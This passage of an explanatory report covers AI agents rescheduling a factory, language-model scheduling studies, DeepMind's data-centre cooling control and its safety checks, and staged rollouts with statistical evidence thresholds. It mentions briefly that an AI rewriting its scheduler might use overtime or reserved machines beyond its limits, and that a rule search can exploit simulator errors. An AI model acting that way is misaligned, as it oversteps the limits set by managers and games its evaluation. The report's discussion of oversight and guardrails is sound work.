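If the pump plant reschedules every night, everyone knows when the plan will change, but when a lathe fails at 9:00, the shop works to an outdated plan for the rest of the day. If the plant reschedules after every event, it would make a new schedule about four times a minute to handle its 2,000 daily exceptions. A sensible compromise is to make a new schedule each night and change it during the day only for larger events, such as a machine stoppage of more than 30 minutes.

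Timefold's *Repeated planning*, part of the documentation for a commercial planning solver, advises against delaying a plan because the facts may change, since an incomplete plan is better than none. If a lathe is down and nobody knows how long the repair will take, the plant could still schedule the next four hours and leave later jobs unassigned.

### Shifting, repairing and rebuilding

Suppose a lathe fails at 8:00 and works again at 10:00. It has four jobs that day, and the original schedule leaves it idle from 14:00 to 16:00. (All figures for the plant are invented.)

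| Job | Due | Original schedule | Everything two hours later | Repaired schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housings | 12:00 | 8:00–10:00 | 10:00–12:00 | 10:00–12:00 |
| Shafts | 16:00 | 10:00–13:00 | 12:00–15:00 | 13:00–16:00 |
| Impellers | 14:00 | 13:00–14:00 | 15:00–16:00 | 12:00–13:00 |
| Covers | 18:00 | 16:00–18:00 | 18:00–20:00 | 16:00–18:00 |
| Total lateness | | None | 4 hours | None |

The simplest response is to shift jobs later, which engineers call the right-shift rule. It needs almost no computing, and the crew runs the jobs in the order it expects. But the impellers and covers are both two hours late. A slightly better version uses the idle time in the afternoon, so the covers start on time and only the impellers are late.

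Repairing the schedule means changing only the part that the breakdown affects. Here, swapping the shafts and impellers gets every job done on time, and the lathe is back on its original schedule from 16:00. Aiming to rejoin the original schedule at a chosen time is called match-up scheduling. Another repair method traces the delay from job to job and leaves alone every job with enough slack to absorb it.

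Rebuilding discards the rest of the schedule and computes a new one for all unfinished jobs. It could not improve on the repair in this example, but in a shop with 30 machines it may find a better schedule by moving work between them. It takes the most computing and can move jobs that the breakdown did not affect.

These methods suit different levels of authority. The pump plant could use the right-shift rule as its fallback and let the agent make small repairs by itself. A rebuild moves so many jobs that it would normally exceed the agent's limits, so the agent would send it to a planner as a proposal.

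### Why a stable schedule matters

Schedule stability is how little a new schedule differs from the one people are already working to. Aytug and colleagues think researchers often overlook one of a schedule's main functions, letting everyone see what is coming. Crews use the schedule to position work, tools and operators in advance. After a large change, they have to retool machines, reassign operators and interrupt half-finished work. The same article reports that practitioners often say a factory has a momentum, which violent schedule changes disrupt.

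The effects reach beyond the factory, because many companies continuously share their schedules with suppliers, who use them to time deliveries. If the pump plant moves its impeller job from Thursday to Tuesday and then back again, the foundry may have rushed castings that the plant doesn't need yet. Small changes at one company can cause larger ones at its suppliers, and even larger ones at the companies that supply them. Herrmann (2001), in *Improving Manufacturing System Performance through Rescheduling*, calls these disruptions to existing plans "nervousness" and lists them among the drawbacks of rescheduling, along with the computing and human effort it takes.

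A schedule can also contain deliberate slack that software may wrongly treat as waste. Aytug and colleagues describe how some planners move risky work out of busy periods, prepare backup plans for critical jobs, and commit the least flexible machines first so that a versatile machine stays free for emergencies. An agent that minimises lateness would probably fill the versatile machine with work, leaving nothing in reserve for the next breakdown. The plant can prevent this by making reserved capacity one of the agent's limits.

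Some companies also use the schedule to judge how well a crew performed. If an agent rewrites the schedule at 10:00, managers need to keep the earlier version too, or they may judge the crew against a target that changed during the shift.

Which plan looks better depends on how people measure stability. Shifting everything on the lathe changes four start times but keeps the jobs in the same order. The repair changes three start times and swaps two jobs. A crew that has laid out its tools in sequence may prefer shifting everything, while a supplier that has to deliver material for the covers at 16:00 would prefer the repair.

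### One breakdown, two options

Suppose a milling machine on one of the pump plant's lines fails at 10:00 and several orders will be late. The agent has five limits for breakdowns. It may resequence at most five jobs, and only within one line. It may not delay any order by more than four hours. It may not use overtime, which is also subject to labour law. It also may not reschedule jobs whose material is staged, meaning that workers have already brought it to the machine. Delays are measured against the plant's internal due times, which are a day before shipping, so a four-hour delay doesn't change a customer's delivery date.

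The agent's scheduling software finds two options.

| What the guardrail checks | Limit | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines affected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jobs moved | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Longest delay to an order | 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Overtime | None | None | 2 hours |
| Jobs with staged material moved | None | None | None |
| Total lateness | No limit | 10 hours | 6 hours |

Option A passes every check, so the agent may execute it. Option B moves too many jobs and needs overtime, so the agent may only propose it to a planner, even though it reduces total lateness by four hours.

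If both options begin with the same job, the agent can start that job while the planner considers option B. If they begin with different jobs, executing A may make B impossible. The plant therefore needs a rule for how long the agent should wait before executing A, and an idle line is a good reason to keep that wait short.

Limits on rescheduling also need a fixed starting point. If the agent delays an order by three hours at 10:00 and by another three at 14:00, each change is within the four-hour limit, but the order is now six hours late. The guardrail has to measure delays against the schedule published that morning, not the latest version. Like the spending limits, the cap on moved jobs needs a running total, for example a count of how often the agent has moved each job in a shift, with a limit on that count.

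### How much does a moved job cost?

To compare the options, the plant can put lateness and stability on one scale. Let w be the number of hours of lateness that management considers as bad as moving one job. The score of an option is then

total lateness + w × number of jobs moved

and the lower score wins. Option A scores 10 + 3w and option B scores 6 + 9w.

| Cost of moving one job | Option A | Option B | Better option |
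|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | B |
| Half an hour | 11.5 | 10.5 | B |
| 40 minutes | 12 | 12 | Equal |
| One hour | 13 | 15 | A |

The scores don't include overtime. When a moved job counts as half an hour, option B scores better by only one hour, so it is the worse choice if management considers two hours of overtime worse than one hour of lateness.

The plant can measure part of w, such as the 20 minutes a crew may need to change tools for each moved job. Other effects are harder to measure, such as a supplier's annoyance or a crew that stops preparing work in advance because the schedule keeps changing. Aytug and colleagues note that different groups use the same schedule for different purposes and often have conflicting goals. The sales department sees the late orders, while the shop floor deals with the moved jobs, so someone responsible for both has to choose the weight.

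If management doesn't choose the weight, the software's default applies. A program that minimises only lateness gives moved jobs a weight of zero and would recommend option B. Past decisions can help management find a reasonable value. If planners have regularly chosen plans like A over plans like B, and overtime was not the reason, they have been treating a moved job as worse than 40 minutes of lateness.

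The weight determines which option the agent prefers, but the agent may carry out that option only if it falls within the limits. Lowering w to half an hour therefore doesn't let the agent carry out option B. The agent will instead propose options like B more often, which adds to the planners' workload.

### Letting a language model write the schedule

Solvers, programs that search for the best schedule under stated constraints, have handled problems like the breakdown example for decades without a language model. Researchers are now testing what a language model can add, and the main design choice is what it should produce.

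In *DScheLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the model write the new schedule itself in simple cases. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Huawei model on 20,000 examples with solutions from an exact solver. In a fast mode, the model reads the current schedule and one event, such as a machine needing maintenance, and writes a revised schedule. In a slow mode, it handles several events one after another and writes an updated description of the problem, which a solver turns into a schedule.

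The tests used a classic benchmark with six jobs and six machines, and 30 cases for each mode. In fast mode, 22 of the 30 schedules were feasible and 14 were optimal. The eight infeasible schedules broke at least one constraint, for example by putting two jobs on one machine at the same time or running a job's steps in the wrong order. With only 30 cases, the true share of feasible schedules could plausibly be between 56% and 86%.

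A guardrail can catch infeasible schedules with ordinary code that checks each machine for overlapping jobs. If a schedule fails the check, the pump plant's agent could use the right-shift rule instead. But a feasibility check doesn't detect when a valid schedule is much longer than it needs to be. A solver can also compute the exact answer to a problem this small, so there is little reason to accept a 27% failure rate.

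The slow mode is the more promising design for a plant. The solver accepted the format of all its outputs, but a correctly formatted output can still contain wrong values. If a message includes "five hours" and the model enters eight, the solver will optimize the schedule using the wrong number. To help catch such errors, the software could show a planner each changed value next to the sentence it came from.

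Zhang and colleagues also let the model choose its own mode. It chose correctly in every case with one event, but chose the slow mode in only a third of the cases with several events. The training examples separated the two modes by the number of events, so a program that counts events could choose more reliably than the model did.

### Letting a language model write the rules

A dispatching rule is a formula for choosing the next job whenever a machine becomes free, such as "run the shortest job first." These rules work almost instantly and people can read them, but a fixed rule may perform badly when a breakdown moves the bottleneck to another machine. A language model can write a better rule for the new situation, but it is far too slow to choose each job.

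*Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes a scheduling system called RACE-Sched. A fast program applies the current rule to every decision without ever waiting for the language model, which works on a better rule in the background.

The background work starts after a set number of decisions or when performance falls. To detect a fall, the software compares the latest value of a performance measure with the best value in a recent period. If the pump plant's best recent rate was 20 jobs an hour and the rate falls to 17, the 15% drop would exceed a 10% threshold and start the search for a new rule.

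The language model receives a summary of the shop and writes a short strategy, such as prioritizing jobs that need the bottleneck machine. It then turns the strategy into a small Python function that scores each possible assignment. The software allows the function only a few commands and discards any code that won't compile. As a starting point, the model gets earlier rules from a library, taken from shops with similar numbers of jobs and machines.

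Each new rule then goes into a sandbox, a simulation separate from the live system. The sandbox runs the old and new rules under the same constraints and kinds of disturbance, and the new rule has to pass three tests. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average makespans of the old and new rules over n simulated runs, and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, which measure how widely the results vary. The relative improvement, (μ₁ − μ₂) / μ₁, has to reach a set minimum. So does the improvement divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of runs. The third test uses the statistic

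T = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

which is large when chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

Suppose the pump plant simulates 20 days and a new rule cuts the average makespan from 30 hours to 28.5, a 5% improvement. If both standard deviations are two hours, T is about 2.4, which is fairly good evidence. If they are six hours, T is only 0.8, and the same improvement could easily be luck. The plant should also count failed candidates, because if a test lets through 5% of useless rules and the model submits 20 useless rules, one will pass on average.

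A new rule that passes replaces the old one in a single step, so no machine uses a mix of the two. In the tests, the fast program took less than 0.1 milliseconds per decision, while writing and testing a new rule took between 77 and 114 seconds.

#### Approving a rule instead of an action

In RACE-Sched, any new rule that passes the sandbox goes live without a person's approval. The system records a short explanation of why it accepted or rejected each candidate. A company that wants more control could have a planner approve each new rule without having to approve each job.

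| | Approving each action | Approving a rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner reads | One proposed job and the facts behind it | A formula and its results on simulated days |
| Time for 600 decisions in a shift | 20 hours at two minutes each | Perhaps 30 minutes |
| Effect of a wrong approval | One badly chosen job | Bad choices until someone withdraws the rule |
| Knowledge that can affect the decision | Anything the planner remembers today | Only what the rule takes into account |

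The last row matters most on unusual days. A planner who approves each job may remember that a customer phoned an hour ago, but a rule that ranks jobs by due date and length does not account for the call, no matter who approved the rule.

The plant should therefore keep the guardrail running after a planner has approved a rule. If the rule selects a job whose material hasn't arrived, the guardrail blocks it even though the rule is valid. An approval should also cover only specific conditions. A rule that a planner approves for running without the milling machine should expire when the machine is repaired.

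Waiting for approval of a new rule does less harm than waiting for approval of a single action. If a planner takes 20 minutes to read the rule, the machines keep running under the old one, and the plant loses only the improvement the new rule would have made in that time. A machine waiting for approval of its next job is idle and produces nothing.

Dispatching rules still conflict with schedule stability because they choose each job at the last moment and, by themselves, produce no schedule for crews and suppliers to see. The plant could simulate the rule for the next two days and publish the result as a forecast, but every change of rule would change the forecast. RACE-Sched's only objective is to reduce makespan, with no penalty for moving jobs, so the plant would have to add one to the sandbox tests.

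#### Results on benchmark problems

Cao and colleagues tested RACE-Sched on simulated benchmark problems. They compared it with ReflecSched, an earlier system in which a language model guides scheduling by analyzing simulations, and with several reinforcement-learning schedulers, which learn by trial and error. The table shows how far each system's results were from the best known solutions, so lower figures are better. Both language-model systems used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

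| Benchmark | RACE-Sched | ReflecSched | Best reinforcement-learning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small generated problems | 9.5% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Normal generated problems | 5.3% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Extended classic problems | 6.4% | 15.9% | 17.5% |
| Semiconductor equipment | 11.1% | 9.6% | 11.0% |

RACE-Sched was clearly better on the normal and classic problems. On small problems it did worse than ReflecSched with all three sizes of the general Qwen3 model, although a version using a specialised coding model had the best result of all, 5.0%. It had no clear advantage on the semiconductor problems, which are meant to resemble a real factory most closely. Larger models didn't consistently produce better rules. On the normal problems, the deviation rose from 5.3% with the 8-billion-parameter model to 6.9% with the 32-billion-parameter one.

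Without the library of earlier rules, the average deviation across all the benchmarks rose from 9.4% to 14.1%, though results on the classic problems improved slightly.

In a separate test, which covered only one scenario, an important workstation failed partway through a simulated run. RACE-Sched finished in 29.6 time units, compared with 35.0 for a version that wrote one rule without the library and kept it. The benchmark runs did the fast and slow work one after the other to make the results reproducible, so they don't show how much a shop loses in the minute or two after a machine fails, while the old rule is still in use.

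### Learning from simulated failures

A sandbox score shows that a rule performs badly but not why. Li and Li (2026), in *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces*, give the language model a detailed record of the simulation. Their simulated factory has three production lines and automated vehicles that carry parts between machines. The scheduling program assigns products to lines, ranks transport tasks, assigns a vehicle to each task and schedules vehicle charging.

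The method runs each version of the program ten times, then replays the worst run to create a searchable log. One agent searches the log for bottlenecks and suggests several changes, which other agents write as code. The best new version replaces the old one only if its average score is higher. The program stays fixed during each simulated run.

In the most successful attempt, the log showed that vehicles were running their batteries flat and travelling long distances empty. The new version sent idle vehicles to charge and prioritised nearby tasks, which raised the score from 62.5 to 70.3 out of 100. Later versions put nearly finished products first, until machines at the start of the line ran short of material. The agent then rebalanced the priorities, and the score reached 78.6. Five separate attempts with Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged a final score of 77.5, while conventional methods scored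 in the low 60s. The best program also beat a representative of each conventional method in all 100 matched simulations and kept its lead when random equipment faults occurred.

However, the comparison favours the language model, as Li and Li acknowledge, because the conventional methods could not control charging. Nearly half of the improvement in the best attempt came with the version that introduced early charging, although that version also changed how vehicles were assigned. A planner who had noticed the flat batteries could have added a charging rule to the conventional methods too.

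The logs contributed less than the headline comparison suggests. Removing them lowered the average score only from 77.5 to 76.2 with Gemini, and from 72.8 to 69.3 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Both models still did much better than the conventional methods, so most of the advantage probably came from being able to rewrite the program and add new kinds of decision.

That freedom is useful to a plant but also risky, because a language model that can change any part of the scheduling program may start using overtime or spare machines that managers meant to keep in reserve. The limits have to apply to what the finished program does, whatever its code looks like. Managers also have to check the score. Li and Li gave 40% of the weight to production efficiency, 30% to quality and cost, and 30% to vehicle efficiency, but another company might reasonably choose other weights and get a different program.

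### When the ordinary rule is already good

*When Do LLM Agents Help?* (Zakerian, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison. It simulates self-driving vehicles that send computing tasks to nearby servers. The problem resembles factory scheduling, with servers in place of machines and tasks in place of jobs. Safety-critical tasks, such as detecting obstacles, have to meet their deadlines, while a map update can be late.

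Zakerian first built a strong conventional scheduler. It collects tasks in groups of 40, puts the safety-critical ones first and assigns each to the server that can finish it soonest. Language-model agents then adjusted the scheduler's settings once per group. Under a steady load, their adjustments brought no improvement.

When 40 extra urgent tasks arrived in the middle of a run, the scheduler completed 76.3% of safety-critical tasks on time with the language model and 75.7% without it. The gain is statistically significant but small. The best possible schedule would have completed about 83%, so the language model closed less than a tenth of the gap. When a server failed instead, the gain was 0.14 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The conventional scheduler already sent work to the remaining servers.

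An ordinary change to the scheduler had a much larger effect. Handling tasks in groups of 40, instead of one by one as they arrived, let the scheduler put urgent tasks first, which raised on-time completion of safety-critical tasks from 79.5% to 89.6%. This also lowered the completion rate of less important tasks from 80.8% to 73.1%.

The gain may be small partly because the language model, Claude Haiku, was a small one and could adjust only a few settings, whereas Li and Li's agents could rewrite the program. But Li and Li's results also started from a much weaker baseline. The pump plant should therefore improve its dispatching rule before it pays for a language model, and then measure the model against the improved rule. It might find, for example, that collecting exceptions for ten minutes before changing the schedule helps more than a new agent.

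### Noticing that the shop has changed

A new rule can help only if something triggers the search for one. A breakdown sets off an alarm, but other changes don't, such as a lathe running 15% slower after a repair or a new alloy wearing out tools faster.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents notice such changes. In simulated tasks, some set in manufacturing, agents had to work out a hidden rule that linked conditions to the best action. Partway through, the rule changed without warning. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. Average scores were 6.2 points higher when the rule stayed the same.

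Gathering more evidence didn't guarantee a better result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran more experiments than any other model, an average of 113 per task, and scored 53. The models that could correctly describe what had changed did best.

The pump plant should therefore not rely on the agent to notice that its knowledge is out of date. It can compare each job's planned time with its actual time and raise an alarm when a machine runs more than 10% slower than planned for 20 jobs in a row. The alarm could start the search for a new rule and, until a planner has looked at the machine, reduce the number of jobs the agent may move.

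### From the simulator to the plant

All four scheduling studies used simulations, and none took place in a working factory. The simulations leave out crews that ignore a new sequence because the right tools are on the other side of the building, and suppliers that stop trusting the plant's delivery schedule. A rule that changes the schedule every few minutes incurs no penalty in a simulation unless someone has included one in the model.

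Li and Li state that operational use would require a simulator that engineers have validated and calibrated against the real system. Cao and colleagues say that the sandbox must reflect the main kinds of disturbance in the shop where it is used, and that handling an entirely new kind may take several rounds of rule-writing.

Errors in the simulator matter more when software uses it to search for the best rule. Suppose the pump plant's simulator is set to allow 20 minutes for a tool change that really takes 45. A rule that changes tools ten times a day will look better in simulation than it is, because the simulator leaves out more than four hours of lost machine time each day. A language model that tries hundreds of rules is likely to find one that scores well because of this error. Before letting any new rule control machines, the plant can run last month's jobs and breakdowns through the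 simulator under the old rule and check whether the simulated finishing times match the recorded ones.

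## What evidence justifies moving a system from advice to action?

A company can let a system act on a type of decision once it has good evidence that the system's error rate is below the escalation threshold for that type. Simulations and a period of advice provide some of this evidence. The rest comes only from letting the system act, so companies usually extend its authority in stages, starting where mistakes do little harm. Engineers have published unusually detailed accounts of this process for cooling plants.

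### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. The operators also said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand. This was a good reason to want the system to control the equipment directly, but it didn't show that doing so would be safe.

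By August 2018, an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then sent the data centre the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety constraints.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Three of them work before any setting changes:

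- The system estimates how uncertain it is about each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- Two layers of software check the chosen action. The software in the cloud compares it with constraints that the operators wrote, and the control system on site compares it with its own.
- The cloud software and the equipment stay in constant communication, presumably so that a lost connection doesn't go unnoticed.

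The other five deal with things going wrong:

- Software continuously monitors whether the AI is violating a safety constraint.
- After a violation, control switches automatically to a neutral state.
- The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment.
- The ordinary rules that run most industrial plants stay ready as a backup.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

The check on site is especially valuable because it still works if the cloud software has a fault. It plays the same role as the spending rule inside the pump plant's purchasing system. The ordinary rules matter just as much, because they keep the data centre cool when the AI is switched off, with only some loss of energy savings.

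Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

By Google's own figures, its data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling when AI control launched than they had before, and about 30% less nine months later. Weather, new equipment or a different workload could explain part of the difference. One operator said the system had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water, which suggests that the season affects the savings.

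Google's earlier figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy from the 2016 recommendations, became the industry's best-known benchmark. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to the figure's lack of peer review and reproducibility.

### A controlled test in two buildings

DeepMind and Google later tested a successor with Trane, which provides building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, the AI set the targets for a chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air.

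The AI chooses 12 settings every five minutes, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps in use. It first generates up to 100,000 combinations that respect fixed limits on the settings. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 sensor readings that also have limits. Let μ be the average of the ten predictions for a reading, σ their standard deviation and u the upper limit. The system keeps a combination only if

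μ + ασ ≤ u

where α sets the safety margin. Luo and colleagues used α = 1.

Suppose the water may not exceed 45°F and the ten networks predict an average of 44.5°F for each of two combinations. The system adds the standard deviation of the predictions, σ, to the average and discards any combination whose total exceeds the limit. It keeps the first combination, where σ is 0.3°F and the total is 44.8°F, and discards the second, where σ is 0.8°F and the total is 45.3°F. The more the predictions vary, the further below the limit their average must be. This protection fails if all ten networks make the same mistake.

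From the remaining combinations, the system usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it tries a promising combination with a less certain prediction, to learn from the result. If no combination remains, the old rule-based controller takes over.

The researchers alternated the two controllers daily for about three months at each site to compare them fairly. They ignored the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's settings could still matter, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, and it kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the old controller did.

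These figures are smaller than Google's but more convincing, because both controllers were tested in the same building and season. Engineers had also tuned the old controllers before the trials, which made them harder to improve on. But the trials covered only two sites and avoided the extremes of summer and winter. The savings were smaller on hot days with high demand, when the equipment runs near full capacity and there is less to optimise.

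#### Why the old data were not enough

The researchers began with less than a year of records from the old controller, which had kept many settings constant. Their first networks used the weather and cooling demand to predict energy use accurately on past data, but the predictions often didn't depend on the settings. A network with this flaw can't be used to choose an action because it can't predict how changing a setting would affect energy use.

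To detect this, Luo and colleagues wrote tests based on relationships experts already knew. For example, running two chillers when one would do wastes energy, so the prediction should change when the number of chillers changes. They averaged the results into one score and used it as the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

The networks could not learn some relationships, such as the effect of the number of condenser water pumps, until the researchers trained them only on data from periods when the AI was in control. The old controller had produced about ten times as much data, but it had varied the settings too little to show their effects.

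### Cooling controllers since 2022

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) classes the work with Trane as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. Others have since tested direct control in working data centres. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learned controller ran for 2,000 hours in total in a large data centre, with savings of 14% to 21%, without violating any safety or operating constraint. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a similar approach to setting airflow.

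Jim Gao, who led DeepMind's energy team, now runs the cooling company Phaidra, according to Phaidra's *breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management*. In a press release, Phaidra (2026) says that its agent sends settings directly to the liquid-cooling equipment in live AI data centres. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, a delay of three to five minutes. The agent monitors the computers' power use instead and responds in under ten seconds. The company reports that this made temperature overshoots 75% to 80% smaller, and that the cloud provider CoreWeave is extending the agents across its liquid-cooled data centres. A copilot would not work for this task because nobody could approve each change within ten seconds.

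Systems that only advise are still common, however. Phaidra also sells Prism, which *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) describes as a read-only layer that spots irregularities and guides operators. FLUIX AI (2026), a competitor, says most AI in data centres only monitors and advises. FLUIX let its own system control the cooling at one site in Tennessee within limits that the operators set. The company's headline saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day is modelled.

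Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators would save at their own sites. A company considering letting AI control its cooling directly therefore needs evidence from its own plant.

### Five stages

The order varies, but a cautious company usually goes through something like these five stages.

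| Stage | What happens at the pump plant | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The agent works through last month's exceptions | Whether it breaks rules or makes obvious mistakes | What would have followed a decision nobody took |
| Shadow mode | The agent runs on live data, and the software only records its choices | Whether live data arrive complete and on time, and where the agent and planners differ | The results of the agent's own choices |
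| Advice | Planners see its proposals and decide | Whether the proposals are practical, and what planners know that the agent doesn't | How it would do without planners to reject its mistakes |
| Action on a small share | The agent acts on some parts or one production line | Real costs, savings and side effects | Rare failures, and effects that appear only at full scale |
| Wider limits | The agent takes more types of action, or larger ones | Long-term results and some rarer failures | Anything outside the current limits |

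#### Replay

Replaying past records takes few resources and is harmless, but even a large set of records may lack the situations that a new policy would create. Rawat shows this with a simulated shop choosing among six discount policies. The best policy was to offer no discounts, because customers who often get discounts come to expect them.

One test used records from a period when the shop had set discounts at random, so they included every possible discount. A standard method still failed to rank the six policies. The correlation between its estimates and the true ranking was −0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Customers in the records had become used to discounts, so few of them resembled the customers the best policy would have produced. With records from seven different past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. A plant that has changed its ordering rules several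 times may therefore have more useful records than one that has kept the same rules for ten years.

#### Shadow mode

Shadow mode also exposes the system to the difficulties of live data, without the risk of letting it act. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for a company's first agent, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in the plan. It lists problems that shadow mode can reveal, including missing data, fragile connections between systems, unnecessary escalations, and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing. At the pump plant, a planner might always phone one supplier because its online stock figures are wrong, whereas the agent would use those figures.

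Suppose the agent chooses 400 purchase orders in shadow mode over 20 days and differs from the planners on 60. (These and the plant's other figures are invented.) The plant can't count all 60 as the agent's errors, because some of the planners' choices will be worse. An experienced buyer reviews the 60 cases and finds the agent wrong in 8, the planner wrong in 15, and both choices acceptable in 37.

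The agent's error rate is then at least 2%, and allowing for chance it could be about 3.6%. Both figures are above the 1.4% threshold for orders where a mistake costs $2,000, but below the 5.7% threshold for orders where it costs $500. The plant could let the agent place the lower-stakes orders and keep the others in shadow mode. The buyer should also check some of the 340 cases where the agent and planner agreed, since both may have relied on the same wrong stock count.

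#### Advice

Once people see the agent's proposals, its results become harder to interpret. If planners reject the worst 20 of 400 proposals, the other 380 will look better than the agent's unaided work. The plant should therefore have someone judge the rejected proposals too and include them in the agent's results.

Approval rates can also mislead. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a design for automating software releases, would let an agent act alone within narrow bounds after people have agreed with 90% of its proposals over 50 actions. Tired reviewers might approve that share of almost any agent's proposals, so the plant should first insert test errors into proposals and measure how many its planners miss.

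#### Action on a small share

Software engineers call the first live stage a canary release. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes shadow mode, in which the existing controller still acts, from a live comparison, in which the new controller handles a share of the cases. It recommends full deployment only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the return to the old system.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that good results on past data do not imply safe behaviour in live work. It recommends that a canary release limit the agent's work or permissions, have a stop condition fixed in advance, and give someone explicit authority to stop the release. The agent must not change itself during the trial, or the company will be monitoring a different system from the one it tested.

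A pilot on a small share of decisions is good evidence for wider use only if that share is typical of the rest. Rawat describes DeepStock, a learned system that decides how much stock to order for Alibaba's shopping site Tmall. In a 2024 pilot on a hand-picked tenth of international products, it cut the average time that goods sat in stock by 9.5 days and also reduced shortages. When Alibaba extended it to all products in 2025, the cut was one day for international products and two for domestic ones, with no change in shortages. Alibaba measured the two results differently, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a company that had planned on a 9.5-day cut would have fallen short. The rollout was still worthwhile, and the system now manages more than 100,000 products.

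The pump plant could compare the agent with its planners by assigning parts at random, with the agent ordering some and the planners ordering the rest for three months. Alternating days worked for cooling but would not work for purchases, because an order the agent places on Monday may arrive on Thursday, when the planners are in charge, and its results would be wrongly credited to them. For resequencing, alternating whole weeks would be better than alternating single days.

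#### Wider limits

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running online services, sets the rule that nobody may claim more for a system than the highest stage it has passed. Under this rule, a successful trial does not justify removing most of the limits at once. A successful trial of $500 orders provides little evidence about $5,000 orders, which may involve other suppliers, longer contracts and different mistakes.

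The survey also found that evidence becomes scarcer as authority increases, because a live trial exposes the business to the errors it is meant to measure. Of 22 systems based on language models, 14 had the lowest level of authority and six could investigate problems but change nothing. Only two could act alone within limits. One had been tested in a study with 20 engineers and five incidents, and the other only on benchmarks. Neither had results from a controlled comparison in live operation.

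### How many decisions without an error are enough?

Suppose an agent makes n independent decisions, each with probability p of being wrong. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is only 5%, an error-free record would be surprising. Solving for that p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the short version to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The short version works well when n is above 30.

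| Decisions without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 210 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% |

The pump plant therefore needs about 210 error-free bearing orders to show that the agent's error rate is below the 1.4% threshold. Sohail and Haider's constrained agent completed or declined 25 tasks without an unsafe change, but its true rate of unsafe changes could still be about 11%.

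Published criteria for widening an agent's limits can be too weak by this standard. The most demanding step in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* requires 100 software releases with no policy violations, but an agent that meets this requirement could still have a true violation rate of up to 3%. The first step requires 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations. An agent could pass by getting 26 right, yet its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%.

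The bound also applies to the cooling results. The 2,000 hours reported by Zhan and colleagues are about 83 days. If each day counts as one trial, a record without violations is compatible with a violation on up to 3.6% of days, or about one every four weeks.

A good agent can easily fail the 210-order test. If its true error rate is 1%, which is low enough, it has only a 12% chance of completing 210 orders without an error. The plant can make the test fairer by allowing one error in about 330 orders, which gives roughly the same bound. But the plant has to choose the rule before the test begins. If it restarts the count after each error, even a bad agent will pass eventually. An agent with a 3% error rate takes about 20,000 decisions on average to produce a run of 210 correct ones, and the plant handles that many exceptions in ten days.

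Someone also has to check all 210 orders properly, because an error that nobody notices counts as a success. At four minutes each, that takes 14 hours.

### When the count is worth less, or starts again

The formula assumes that decisions are independent. The plant's agent could handle 210 exceptions in less than an hour, but they would all depend on the same stock records, suppliers and staff. If the stock records were correct that morning, all 210 decisions would benefit. Where errors tend to come from bad days, counting days is safer than counting decisions, and 60 good days are still consistent with up to 5% of days being bad.

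#### Rare, large losses

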